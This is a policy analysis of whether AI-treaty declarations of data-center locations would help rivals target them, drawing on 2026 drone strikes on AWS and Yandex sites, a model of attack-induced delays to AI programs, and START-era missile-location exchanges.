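Operators sometimes disclose what a site is used for. VNET has described its Ulanqab campus as handling training-related requests, and Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. But such descriptions are broad and can go out of date. A declaration that a named building was training a frontier model this quarter would give a rival new information, so for the largest sites, a declaration probably adds most by disclosing current use.

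A site's use is also the hardest part of a declaration to verify. To confirm it, Baker and colleagues propose security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the traffic between them, power sensors, and interviews with staff. They think states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they treat satellite images as a supplement. Until then, rivals would mostly have to take a declaration of use on trust. A rival that did believe it could use it to spare a chatbot site, but also to find the site doing the training. A state that declared use honestly would therefore put its most valuable building at risk to protect the others.

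### An invented example

Suppose a state has 380 AI data centers of three sizes, and a capable rival already knows about 98% of the large ones, 80% of the medium ones and 30% of the small ones. The numbers are invented, though the percentages roughly follow the drafters' judgments about detection. The state then hands over a complete and honest list.

| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Number of sites | Share the rival already knows | Sites new to the rival | Computing power at the new sites |
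|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 98% | 0.4 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 80% | 12 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 210 | 210,000 |
| Total | 380 | | about 222 | 370,000 |

From the declaration, the rival learns the locations of 222 sites, well over half the list. Nearly all of them are small, and together they hold 370,000 of the state's 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 13%. If the treaty required declarations only for sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, the rival would learn of about 12 sites, with 6% of the state's computing power.

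The 13% depends heavily on how many of the large sites the rival already knows. If it knew only 90% of them, the share would rise to 18%, because each large site has as much computing power as a hundred small ones. A government with weaker intelligence, which knew 90%, 40% and 5% of the sites in the three groups, would learn of 323 sites with 29% of the computing power. A reader who knew only Epoch AI's public database could learn more, since that database covers about half of the world's AI computing power. The example therefore describes the most capable reader and understates what others would learn from a leaked list.

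### Whether the small sites matter most

Counting computing power might miss the dangerous project if it is in one of the small buildings. The drafters calculate that 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which the draft would ban, in about 12 days. In about four months the same site could perform 10²⁵ operations, which Wasil and colleagues give as the approximate scale of the most powerful models in 2024. A single small site could therefore break the treaty, though it could not keep up with the largest data centers, which now have about a thousand times as much computing power.

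A government running a secret project at a small site would leave that site off the list. The 210 small sites that the rival learns about in the example are ones their owner was willing to declare and open to inspectors. Many would belong to universities and ordinary companies. The smallest data center that Clymer's program missed was a university cluster. Attacking such places would do little damage to a state's AI program.

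The list would still help a rival look for secret sites by elimination. If the rival's satellites or informants found a cluster that was not on the list, it would have evidence of a violation without needing to know what the chips were doing. The declared total would be less useful, because China's computing power is uncertain by millions of H100-equivalents and a rival could not tell whether the declared sites accounted for all of it.

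Some small sites would be sensitive even if nothing illegal happened in them. A military or intelligence service may run its models on a few thousand chips in a building that no rival has identified, and the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s would require the state to list it. Detection is much less reliable at this scale than for the largest sites, so the building's address could be very useful to a military planner. A declaration with a low threshold would therefore expose small sites like this far more than well-known data centers.

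## Attacks on data centers in 2026

The first wartime attacks on large commercial data centers came in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. By October, Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's data centers too. No government had declared any of these sites under a treaty, so the attacks give some evidence of what an attacker can do without declared locations.

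### The Gulf

Iran attacked AWS data centers with drones on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran. The drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

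AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from fire suppression had caused more damage. The company divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that an accident in one zone leaves the others running. In Bahrain, damage to several zones has effectively taken the whole region offline. In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach. AWS says it is replacing the equipment but has set no date for finishing the repairs, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

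Iran then named American technology companies as targets. In April it published a video of the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi, boasting that it could see the site although it was "hidden by Google". Stargate is part of a planned complex much larger than anything the drones had hit. Emirati leaders presented the plan to President Trump in May 2025. The complex would need 5 gigawatts of power, and OpenAI would be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity. By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease, and Reuters reported that the Emirates were revising the plan because of the attacks. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that the government is also considering underground data centers. Insurance has become more expensive across the Gulf. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them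 would be targets if the fighting resumed.

The threat may therefore affect AI more than the drone strikes did. The strikes damaged three cloud data centers, while the revision concerns a campus that could have become one of the largest AI sites in the world. But OpenAI may have had other reasons not to sign, and the plan could still go ahead in a different form.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia damaged a data center in Kyiv on September 23, disrupting a cloud service and internet access for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). Russia then carried out further attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure. Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, whose services include maps, taxis, payments and cloud computing.

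The table lists the strikes in the order the Associated Press reported them in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026), and adds a later one from *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* (Tom's Hardware). For the three Yandex sites, it gives the effects Yandex announced, as quoted in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026).

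| Date in 2026 | Owner and place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Operations "completely halted" |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Part of the infrastructure disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Entire site offline |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | No disruption, according to the bank |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Company gave little detail |
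| Reported October 25 | Finance ministry, Gorodets | Possible disruption to state tax systems |

After the first strike, connections to Yandex's network fell to around 70% of their normal level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (cited in Antoniuk 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Over the following days, banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and AI chatbots suffered disruptions, and some arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, but it lost the use of all or part of three within four days. Such backup plans assume that failures at different sites are mostly unrelated, but an attacker can cause several at once, as Iran also did in the Emirates.

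Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, reported no interruption. It was still building the Balakovo site, so its services probably did not depend on the site yet. Some Russian commentators nevertheless took the lack of interruption as proof that Sberbank's sites were better protected than Yandex's.

### How much the attackers destroyed

The sites that Ukraine hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were running again by November 11. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months, while most experts in the Associated Press report expected them to take months or even years.

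Yandex recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The remaining 2.84%, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, is permanently lost because the equipment is beyond repair and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Yandex has also withdrawn its revenue forecast for the year.

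At both Amazon and Yandex, copied data survived and customers could often move elsewhere within days or weeks, but the buildings and equipment needed months. This is encouraging for the owner of a finished AI model, who can keep copies in several places. But a developer in the middle of training also needs the chips and may not find enough of them free elsewhere, though there has been no such case in either war.

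The effect on Russian AI is disputed. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia far behind in the AI race. Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, all in data centers that Ukraine attacked. They use Nvidia A100 chips, released in 2020, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. But on October 26, Yandex announced that all three had escaped damage and that it had moved them. In The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), the company promised that they would train models again once they were back online. Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down its losses, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked its claim. If it is true, Ukraine shut down three data centers and interrupted the work of the machines that mattered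 most for AI, but destroyed none of them.

### What the attackers knew

Iran and Ukraine found their targets without a compute declaration. Some of the information was public. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a post on Yandex's own blog for the locations of the company's supercomputers. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in 2024 that the Balakovo site would host Russia's most powerful supercomputer, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL. It is not known whether Ukrainian planners used these reports, and they may have had better sources.

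Iran and Ukraine, the attackers, are not superpowers. If they can locate a rival's well-known data centers, the United States, China and Russia presumably can too, so declaring sites like these would not have added much. The worry that declarations would reveal targets therefore looks weak for the largest sites.

These cases don't show how much a list would help attackers target other sites, because news reports cover the buildings that attackers found and hit, not those they looked for and missed. Ukraine might have attacked a dozen smaller Russian computing sites if it had been given their addresses. Or it might have ignored them because it preferred disrupting payments and taxi orders for a week to damaging a university cluster.

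### Why they attacked

Iran said it attacked data centers because of Amazon's support for the US military. Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Benson considers Ukraine's strikes part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses rely on. Russia and Ukraine had already been attacking each other's refineries, power stations, ports and online retailers. Neither Iran nor Ukraine is known to have attacked a data center to stop a frontier AI project.

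The Sberbank strike comes closest to a preventive attack. Reuters described the October attacks as "appearing to target" Russia's AI ambitions, and the supercomputer planned for Balakovo was not due to start until 2027, so damaging the site would reduce Russia's future capabilities more than its current ones. But the description is the reporters' inference, Kyiv gave a different reason, and Russia was not close to leading in AI. Even Sberbank estimates that Russia lags the United States and China by up to nine months, and a university aligned with the Kremlin has put the lag at three to five years.

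What a declaration should contain depends on the attacker's motives. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, which would let a rival spare ordinary chatbot services, protect a site only if the attacker wants to stop a dangerous project. An attacker who wants to hurt the economy has more reason to hit a data center that runs payments and taxis, and declaring that a building served only ordinary customers would make it a more attractive target. Such a declaration would also have done little to protect Amazon, since Iran objected to the company's relationship with the US military. Many sites also have more than one purpose. Two of the Yandex sites trained AI models and ran everyday cloud services, so an honest declaration would have given an attacker two reasons to choose them.

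### From these wars to a preventive attack

Ukraine and Iran were already at war when they attacked data centers, which is the main difference between them and a great power considering a preventive attack. Ukraine had been fighting off a full-scale invasion for more than four years, and the United States was already bombing Iran, so neither Ukraine nor Iran had to worry that hitting a data center would start a war. If China attacked an American data center in peacetime, or the United States attacked a Chinese one, it would start a war with a nuclear-armed country. The two wartime campaigns are therefore weak evidence about whether a government would launch a preventive attack.

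Distance also matters. The finance ministry's data center is more than 600 miles from the front, far less than the distance between the United States and China. Russia's air defenses failed to stop the drones, and one analyst quoted by ABC News says Russia has too few of them for so large a country. The United States and China also have large territories to defend, but an attacker would first have to reach them. Ukraine hit six sites in a neighboring country, so the 2026 attacks don't refute Mazarr's doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

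Ukraine struck what Reuters called Russia's biggest data center, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the critics of MAIM who expect fear of nuclear retaliation to prevent such attacks. The evidence is limited, because Russia had already endured months of attacks on its refineries, and a cloud company's servers are worth much less to a government than an AI project that it expects to decide its future.

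The attacks also show that governments now attack commercial data centers in war, whatever the law of war says about such targets. If the parties to an AI treaty exchanged lists of data centers and later went to war over something else, they would still have those lists. Even an attacker that did not fear superintelligence could use the list to find the buildings with the most computing power and strike them to disrupt the other side's economy and armed forces. For treaty designers, this may be a more realistic danger than a surprise attack on a training run, and inspections that calm fears about AI would not remove it.

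### How attacks change the value of a list

Owners who have been attacked, or expect to be, make their data centers harder to find. Russia's authorities are considering underground data centers, and Russian companies are looking for capacity abroad, especially in Kazakhstan, though in some cases only for backups. Russian law has required companies to store data in Russia, while Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries. If more computing power moves underground or abroad, a rival will be able to find less of it through satellites and public sources, and will learn more from a declaration.

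The locations of Yandex's supercomputers, for example, were public until October. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that the company afterward described their destination only as "new computing sites". The machines are far smaller than a frontier data center, which helps explain how Yandex could move them within about two weeks of the last strike on its sites. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice for moving chips. Without an exception for emergencies, an owner under attack would have to leave its chips in a damaged building for two weeks and then tell the other parties, possibly including the attacker, where it had taken them.

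## How far an attack could delay an AI program

The drone strikes of 2026 disrupted cloud services for days or weeks and left buildings that need months of repair. But no government has tried to destroy most of another country's AI chips, so estimates of how far that would set back an AI program come from models. The most direct is a 2026 quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese compute, in which even extensive attacks delay the victim's progress toward superintelligence by only about one to five years.

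### How the model works

The modeler begins with the amount of "effective compute" that a developer would need to train a superintelligent model. Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half as many chips doubles effective compute. The model gives the dates when each country would reach the required amount with and without an attack. The delay is the time between those dates.

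The modeler takes the growth of the world's compute from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. *Compute Forecast* projects that the total will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Each country's share comes from other estimates. The modeler gives China about 14% and lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming the United States will have cut off part of China's chip supply. Software progress follows a model by the AI Futures Project, in which more compute speeds up the search for better algorithms.

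The scenarios differ in how much of a country's compute the attacker destroys, whether chip production suffers too, and whether the attacks continue. A single attack that destroys 50% to 90% of existing compute delays superintelligence very little. Losing chip production causes a delay nearly ten times as long at its peak, but the effect fades as the country installs the chips it needs. Combining the two mainly makes the effect last longer. The delay is much greater if the attacker also keeps destroying most new data centers as they open, which amounts to a long war. An attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by no more than three years in any scenario.

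The modeler conservatively estimates that a serious attack would involve several dozen sites, including chip factories. An attack would be harder for China, because the United States has many more data centers and China's military is less able to reach them. China also depends on imported Nvidia chips, so damaging the American chip supply would hurt its own program. A list of data centers would not help an attacker find chip factories, which are few and well known.

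### Replacing and pooling compute

Compute has been growing so fast that most of what a country will own in two years has not been built yet, so an attack today cannot destroy it. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, loses 90 of them, and keeps adding chips as planned. The table compares three growth rates. The first is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the second is Dean's forecast. The third is the rate that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects by 2031.

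| Yearly growth in total compute | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall after two years | Time to regain the level before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30% | 10% | 7 months |
| 2.25 times | 40% | 18% | Under 10 months |
| 1.25 times | 72% | 58% | Almost 3 years |

Recent chip sales make the faster rows believable. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Three months of shipments from one supplier could therefore replace all the computing power a leading developer had less than a year earlier.

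The arithmetic assumes that a data center is ready for the new chips. Brookings notes that grid connections can take years in some parts of the United States, and that permits, components and skilled labor can cause further delay. A victim might therefore have the chips but nowhere to run them, so owners would have good reason to rebuild at sites where the power connection had survived.

A government could also gather the surviving chips into one project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, served cloud customers or belonged to smaller developers. If the leading project used a fifth of its country's compute and an attack destroyed three quarters of the total, the government could give the project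 nine-tenths of what was left. The project would then have 22.5% of the original total, slightly more than before the attack.

The modeler assumes a share of nine-tenths, with all of it going to research and none to customers. Under that assumption, pooling nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both data centers and chip factories. After a milder attack, the leading project can end up better off than without any attack.

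That is probably too optimistic for the victim. The surviving chips would be of several makes and in many places, and their owners would lose their businesses. But companies already rent compute to each other on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. A government in an emergency could presumably transfer more, though perhaps not nine-tenths.

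The third reason the delay is short is that algorithms can keep improving after an attack on data centers. Researchers keep what they have learned and can go on experimenting with the chips they still have. As their methods improve, the victim needs fewer chips to reach the same goal.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The modeler assumes that the victim wants to keep racing and spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. If the victim gave up or negotiated, the delay could be much longer, but that would be a political success for the attacker and would depend little on how many chips were destroyed. A wartime crash program could shorten the delay, since the victim might build faster than it had planned.

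Private investors are less dependable than a government at war. The modeler concedes that few of them, or their insurers, would want to pay for billion-dollar targets, and thinks the state might replace their money. Epoch AI put AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026 and saw no guarantee that it would keep growing quickly. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five largest American cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter, to spend more on investment than their operations brought in. Such companies rely on reserves or lenders, and an attack could frighten the lenders.

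The Iran war has tested investors only mildly. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April, concluded that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of compute but could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. An attack on the American or Chinese mainland would be a much greater shock. If investors left and the government did not replace their funding, the delay would be longer than the model's estimate.

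Dean's growth forecast has held up so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. But growth has slowed. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Dean expected chip output to grow more slowly after 2027, and Europe 2031 expects a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Slower growth would lengthen the delay, as the bottom row of the table shows.

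The assumption about software is harder to check. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite view, that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and that AI cannot speed it up without more chips. They measure ability by "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive a simple rule:

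growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute, where c is a constant.

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too, and each later milestone takes twice as long to reach. Whitfill and colleagues checked one step of the argument on two families of models that differed in size but used the same algorithms. The fit was close, but they do not consider it decisive.

They applied the rule to an expected slowdown in OpenAI's spending and found that it would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%. A single attack followed by normal growth would cause a shorter delay than this slowdown. But under the same rule, a campaign that permanently halved a country's growth in compute would turn a four-year wait into eight. Whether the one-to-five-year estimate is too low for sustained attacks depends largely on whether AI systems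 can improve algorithms without more chips.

Estimates of the damage from losing chip production are even further apart. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and a discussion in which world microprocessor output falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post calls for proper modeling of the question. The one-to-five-year range is therefore best treated as a rough guide, and correcting most of its likely errors would lengthen the estimated delay.

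### Burying and dispersing sites

A state that expected an attack could put its data centers underground, but construction would take three to five times longer, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A site that takes two years to build on the surface would take six to ten underground. Waiting for it would delay the state's program by four to eight years, probably longer than the attack would. If the state kept using its surface sites in the meantime, it would still be vulnerable in the years that mattered most. Similarly, Delaney argues that the United States might defend its program successfully and still lose so much time and money that China caught up.

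Semafor reports that some data centers would also be difficult to fit underground because they cover millions of square feet. After the drone strikes on Amazon, the industry newsletter Data Center Richness described underground sites as an expensive niche, mostly in existing caves, mines and military shelters. These sites can protect a bank's records or a copy of a finished model much more easily than they can house a large training run.

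Hiding a site may be cheaper than armoring it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines secret sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds underwater sites feasible only under demanding conditions, chiefly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and ordinary industrial buildings are the easiest option. Hidden sites can still be discovered, however, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that vibration and noise sensors are especially useful for finding underground facilities.

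Dispersing data centers would spread the risk without building underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms and training across many sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. For now, the industry is concentrating computing power in larger sites, since companies have not had to plan for missile attacks. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while new capacity worldwide has doubled about every nine months.

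The modeler expects that an attack would lead the victim's government to take control of the surviving compute, move the leading project into protected sites under military or intelligence oversight, and give priority to AI that could defeat the new threat. The attacker would gain a few years but would then face a more secretive and more hostile program. A government that has just lost its declared sites is also unlikely to declare the next ones, so the attacker would probably have no target list for a second attack.

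### When a list would matter most

As long as most compute is in a few dozen very large sites, a capable rival can find them without a declaration, and losing them delays the owner less than their size suggests. If a state spread its compute over hundreds of medium-sized sites, a rival would learn much more from the list but would have to hit many more places. The list is most useful to an attacker between these extremes, where the sites are too small to find easily but few enough to attack.

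An attacker could also use a full register to locate chips that survived a first attack. This matters because pooling those chips is one of the victim's best ways to recover, and only repeated attacks produce the longest delays in the model. The register would become outdated as the victim moved its chips and stopped reporting, but some of the buildings would stay where they were.

Early in a race, an attacker can delay a rival most by interrupting chip production, and it does not need a list of data centers to do that. It also has little evidence then that the rival's program is dangerous enough to justify a war. Near the end the evidence is better, but the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs, so an attacker has to strike the data centers. A list is therefore most relevant when an attack can delay the program by three years at most. A government that expected to lose its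 independence within months might still consider that delay worthwhile.

The modeler describes a race, but states would exchange declarations under an agreement to limit AI. If the agreement also restricted the supply of new chips, compute growth could fall to the bottom row of the table or lower, and a country that lost 90% of its compute would need nearly three years or longer to replace it. Each declared site would then be a more valuable target than it is today.

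## Missile locations exchanged under the START treaties

Rival governments have already exchanged lists of sites far more dangerous than data centers. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their long-range nuclear missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Moscow in July 1991, and it took effect on December 5, 1994 (*Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*, 1991). By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia carried on the exchange. Baker and colleagues cite this precedent in arguing that states could accept the risk of declaring data centers.

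### What the two sides told each other

The treaty's database, the Memorandum of Understanding, gave the number and type of missiles, launchers and bombers at each base. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, in September 1990 the United States had 2,246 missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,500. Under the treaty's counting rules, each side had a little over 10,000 warheads.

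Each government had to send updated data every six months. Under the State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, it also had to report most changes within five days, with the coordinates of the silo or base. It had to report a new silo within five days of starting to dig, and give the location of a new missile factory at least 90 days before the first missile left it.

Annex J of the Memorandum, *Other Requirements*, sets the rules for stating locations. Each side gave the latitude and longitude of every silo to the nearest minute, a sixtieth of a degree. It had to add seconds only where two similar-looking sites lay within a minute of each other. If the other side still could not tell two sites apart, it could ask, and the owner had 15 days to clarify.

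Both sides also exchanged site diagrams, maps drawn to scale. For a silo base, the diagram showed every silo and the main roads connecting the groups of silos to the maintenance facility. For an air base, it showed the runways, hangars and parking areas. The first diagrams were due within 30 days of signature, but inspections to check the data could not begin until 45 days after the treaty took effect. The treaty took effect more than three years after signature, so each side held the other's diagrams long before it could inspect the bases.

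The public could read most of the database but not the locations. The United States did not normally classify the coordinates of its bases, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep its own from the public. The negotiators therefore moved all coordinates and diagrams into a separate, classified agreement. This also let them register the whole treaty with the United Nations without keeping any part of it secret. They made the change so late that one article still referred inspectors to an annex for the parking sites of missile trains, although the annex no longer listed them.

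Under Annex J, a government could publish its own coordinates and diagrams, but needed permission to publish the other side's. In 1994 the parties agreed on further rules, set out in the State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), that let either side publish much of the information in the notices after three months. For some notices, including those about missile movements, the sender could extend the delay indefinitely. Each side still had to keep the other's coordinates secret, however old they were.

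### How precise the locations were

A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers. A minute of longitude shrinks toward the poles and is about 1.24 kilometers at 48 degrees north, roughly the latitude of the northernmost American missile fields. Rounding to the nearest minute can therefore move a silo by up to 0.93 kilometers north or south and 0.62 kilometers east or west. The largest possible error is the diagonal:

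√(0.93² + 0.62²) ≈ 1.1 kilometers

The average error is about 600 meters.

The rounded coordinates exchanged under the treaties were precise enough to tell an inspector which silo was meant, since American silos stand several kilometers apart, but too vague for aiming a missile. Silos are heavily reinforced, and a typical warhead of the 1980s had to explode within a few hundred meters to destroy one. The most accurate missiles of that time could land half their warheads within 100 to 300 meters of the aim point. If a warhead has to explode within 300 meters, only about one silo in eight is close enough to its rounded position to be destroyed by a warhead that explodes exactly there.

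The diagrams showed each silo, but Annex J allowed pages as small as 21 by 27.9 centimeters. If a missile base 150 kilometers across were drawn on a page of that size, each millimeter would stand for about 0.7 kilometers. Such a diagram would hardly locate a silo more precisely than the coordinates did, though a reader could match its roads to a satellite picture.

Rounding the listed locations protected very little, because both sides had been photographing each other's silos from space since the 1960s. Even a precise list would have added almost no targeting information for silos. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that the notices were meant to help each side understand activities that its satellites detected, and to prepare for inspections.

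### Missiles that move

Satellites were less useful against missiles on trucks and trains, which the Soviet Union had deployed in the 1980s. The negotiators wanted each side to be able to count these missiles without always knowing where they were, so they had the sides declare two kinds of area. A "restricted area", where the trucks had their shelters, could cover at most five square kilometers and hold at most ten launchers. Around it lay a "deployment area" of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than England, where the trucks could train.

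Any number of launchers could leave their restricted areas without notice for training, maintenance or testing, as long as they stayed inside the deployment area. If a launcher was moving to another base, the owner had to give 24 hours' notice and name the destination. The owner also had to report the launcher's position for at least every fourth day it spent outside the deployment area, but only after it had arrived.

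To check the count, either side could ask the other to display some of its launchers to satellites. The owner then had 12 hours to open the shelter roofs and bring out the trucks, and it left them in view until 18 hours after the request. Each side could make seven requests a year, for trucks, trains or bombers, and each request could cover at most a tenth of the other's truck-mounted launchers. An attack during a display would therefore have caught only a small part of the mobile force in the open.

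The table shows what each side learned about the other's forces and what it still had to find out for itself.

| Type of force | What the owner declared | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Each silo, to the nearest minute and on a diagram | Almost nothing |
| Missiles on trucks | Restricted areas and the borders of deployment areas | Where a truck was while out of its shelter |
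| Missiles on trains | Home bases and parking sites | Where a train was while away, for up to half the trains at once |
| Submarines | Bases and piers | Position at sea |
| Heavy bombers | Air bases, hangars and parking areas | Position in flight, and visits to other bases of up to a day |

### Suspending the rules in a crisis

Article XIV allowed either government to declare an "operational dispersal" and send out its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers to make them harder to destroy. The article set no limit on how often a government could do this or for how long. In a separate statement, the two sides agreed to disperse only in a crisis, when a government thought its nuclear forces might not survive otherwise, and said they expected this to be rare.

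A government that dispersed its forces could suspend nearly all notifications, displays and inspections, and the other side could suspend the same obligations without dispersing its own forces. The negotiators allowed these suspensions because meeting the obligations during a dispersal could put the forces at risk or give the other side militarily significant information. They kept the notices of missile tests, since an unannounced test during a crisis could look like an attack. Inspectors stationed permanently at missile factories could also stay.

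A government that dispersed its forces had to announce the dispersal within 18 hours of starting it and give its reasons. Notices resumed within three days of the dispersal's end, and inspections resumed after four. The government then had to supply the information it had withheld, and for 30 days the other side could request up to two extra displays.

An operational dispersal did not protect the silos, because the other side already had their locations and the owner could not move them. A government could hide only what changed, such as the position of a truck or the number of bombers at a base.

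### The fear of an attack on the silos

The exchange came after two decades of American worry about a Soviet counterforce strike. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to put up to ten warheads on its largest missiles and made its missiles more accurate. Strategists such as Paul Nitze feared that part of the Soviet force could destroy most of the roughly 1,000 American silos within half an hour. The president would still have had submarines, but their missiles were then too inaccurate to hit Soviet silos, so he might have given in rather than attack Soviet cities and lose American ones. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on closing this "window of vulnerability".

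The Soviet Union later declared 308 heavy missiles with 3,080 warheads, or about three for each American silo, which shows why people had worried.

One proposed remedy was to make missile locations uncertain again. Jimmy Carter planned to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada. Soviet planners would have known where every shelter was, but not which ones held missiles. The shelter roofs would have had openings so that satellites could occasionally count the missiles. Reagan dropped the plan in 1981. Two years later a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, argued against judging the silos in isolation, because the Soviet Union could not destroy the silos, bombers and submarines all at once.

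Both sides in this debate accepted that the Soviet Union knew where the silos were. They disagreed about how many warheads it had, how accurate those warheads were, and what the president would do after an attack, so a list of silo locations did not affect what worried the strategists.

The other forces also limited what a strike on the silos could achieve. American silos held about 2,450 of the 10,563 warheads that the United States declared, less than a quarter, and most of the rest were on submarines. The Soviet Union also had submarines at sea and mobile missiles. Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left thousands of warheads for retaliation, and neither government could count on the other not to use them.

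START I also reduced the weapons best suited to such an attack. It halved the Soviet heavy missiles to 154, with 1,540 warheads, and separate letters required Moscow to eliminate at least 22 launchers a year until it reached that limit. This left each side with fewer accurate warheads to use against the listed sites, but the threat remained because other Soviet missiles could also hit silos.

The timing also helped, because the two governments exchanged the locations as the Cold War was ending, when neither expected an attack. The exchange caused no trouble in the 1990s but might have in 1980, even though the silos were just as easy to find then.

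### New START and the end of the exchange

START I expired in December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. It kept START I's six-monthly data exchanges and notices.

START I let either government publish the other's first set of base-by-base figures, but under New START each needed the other's agreement to publish anything beyond totals about the other's forces. Each side could still publish data about its own forces, and coordinates and diagrams remained secret.

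Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He cited, among other reasons, Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia's bomber bases, which he said Western specialists had helped to prepare, and he asked why Russia should let the same countries inspect its defense sites. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits until it expired. The United States then stopped sending its data, and from June 2023 it no longer told Russia when missiles and launchers changed location.

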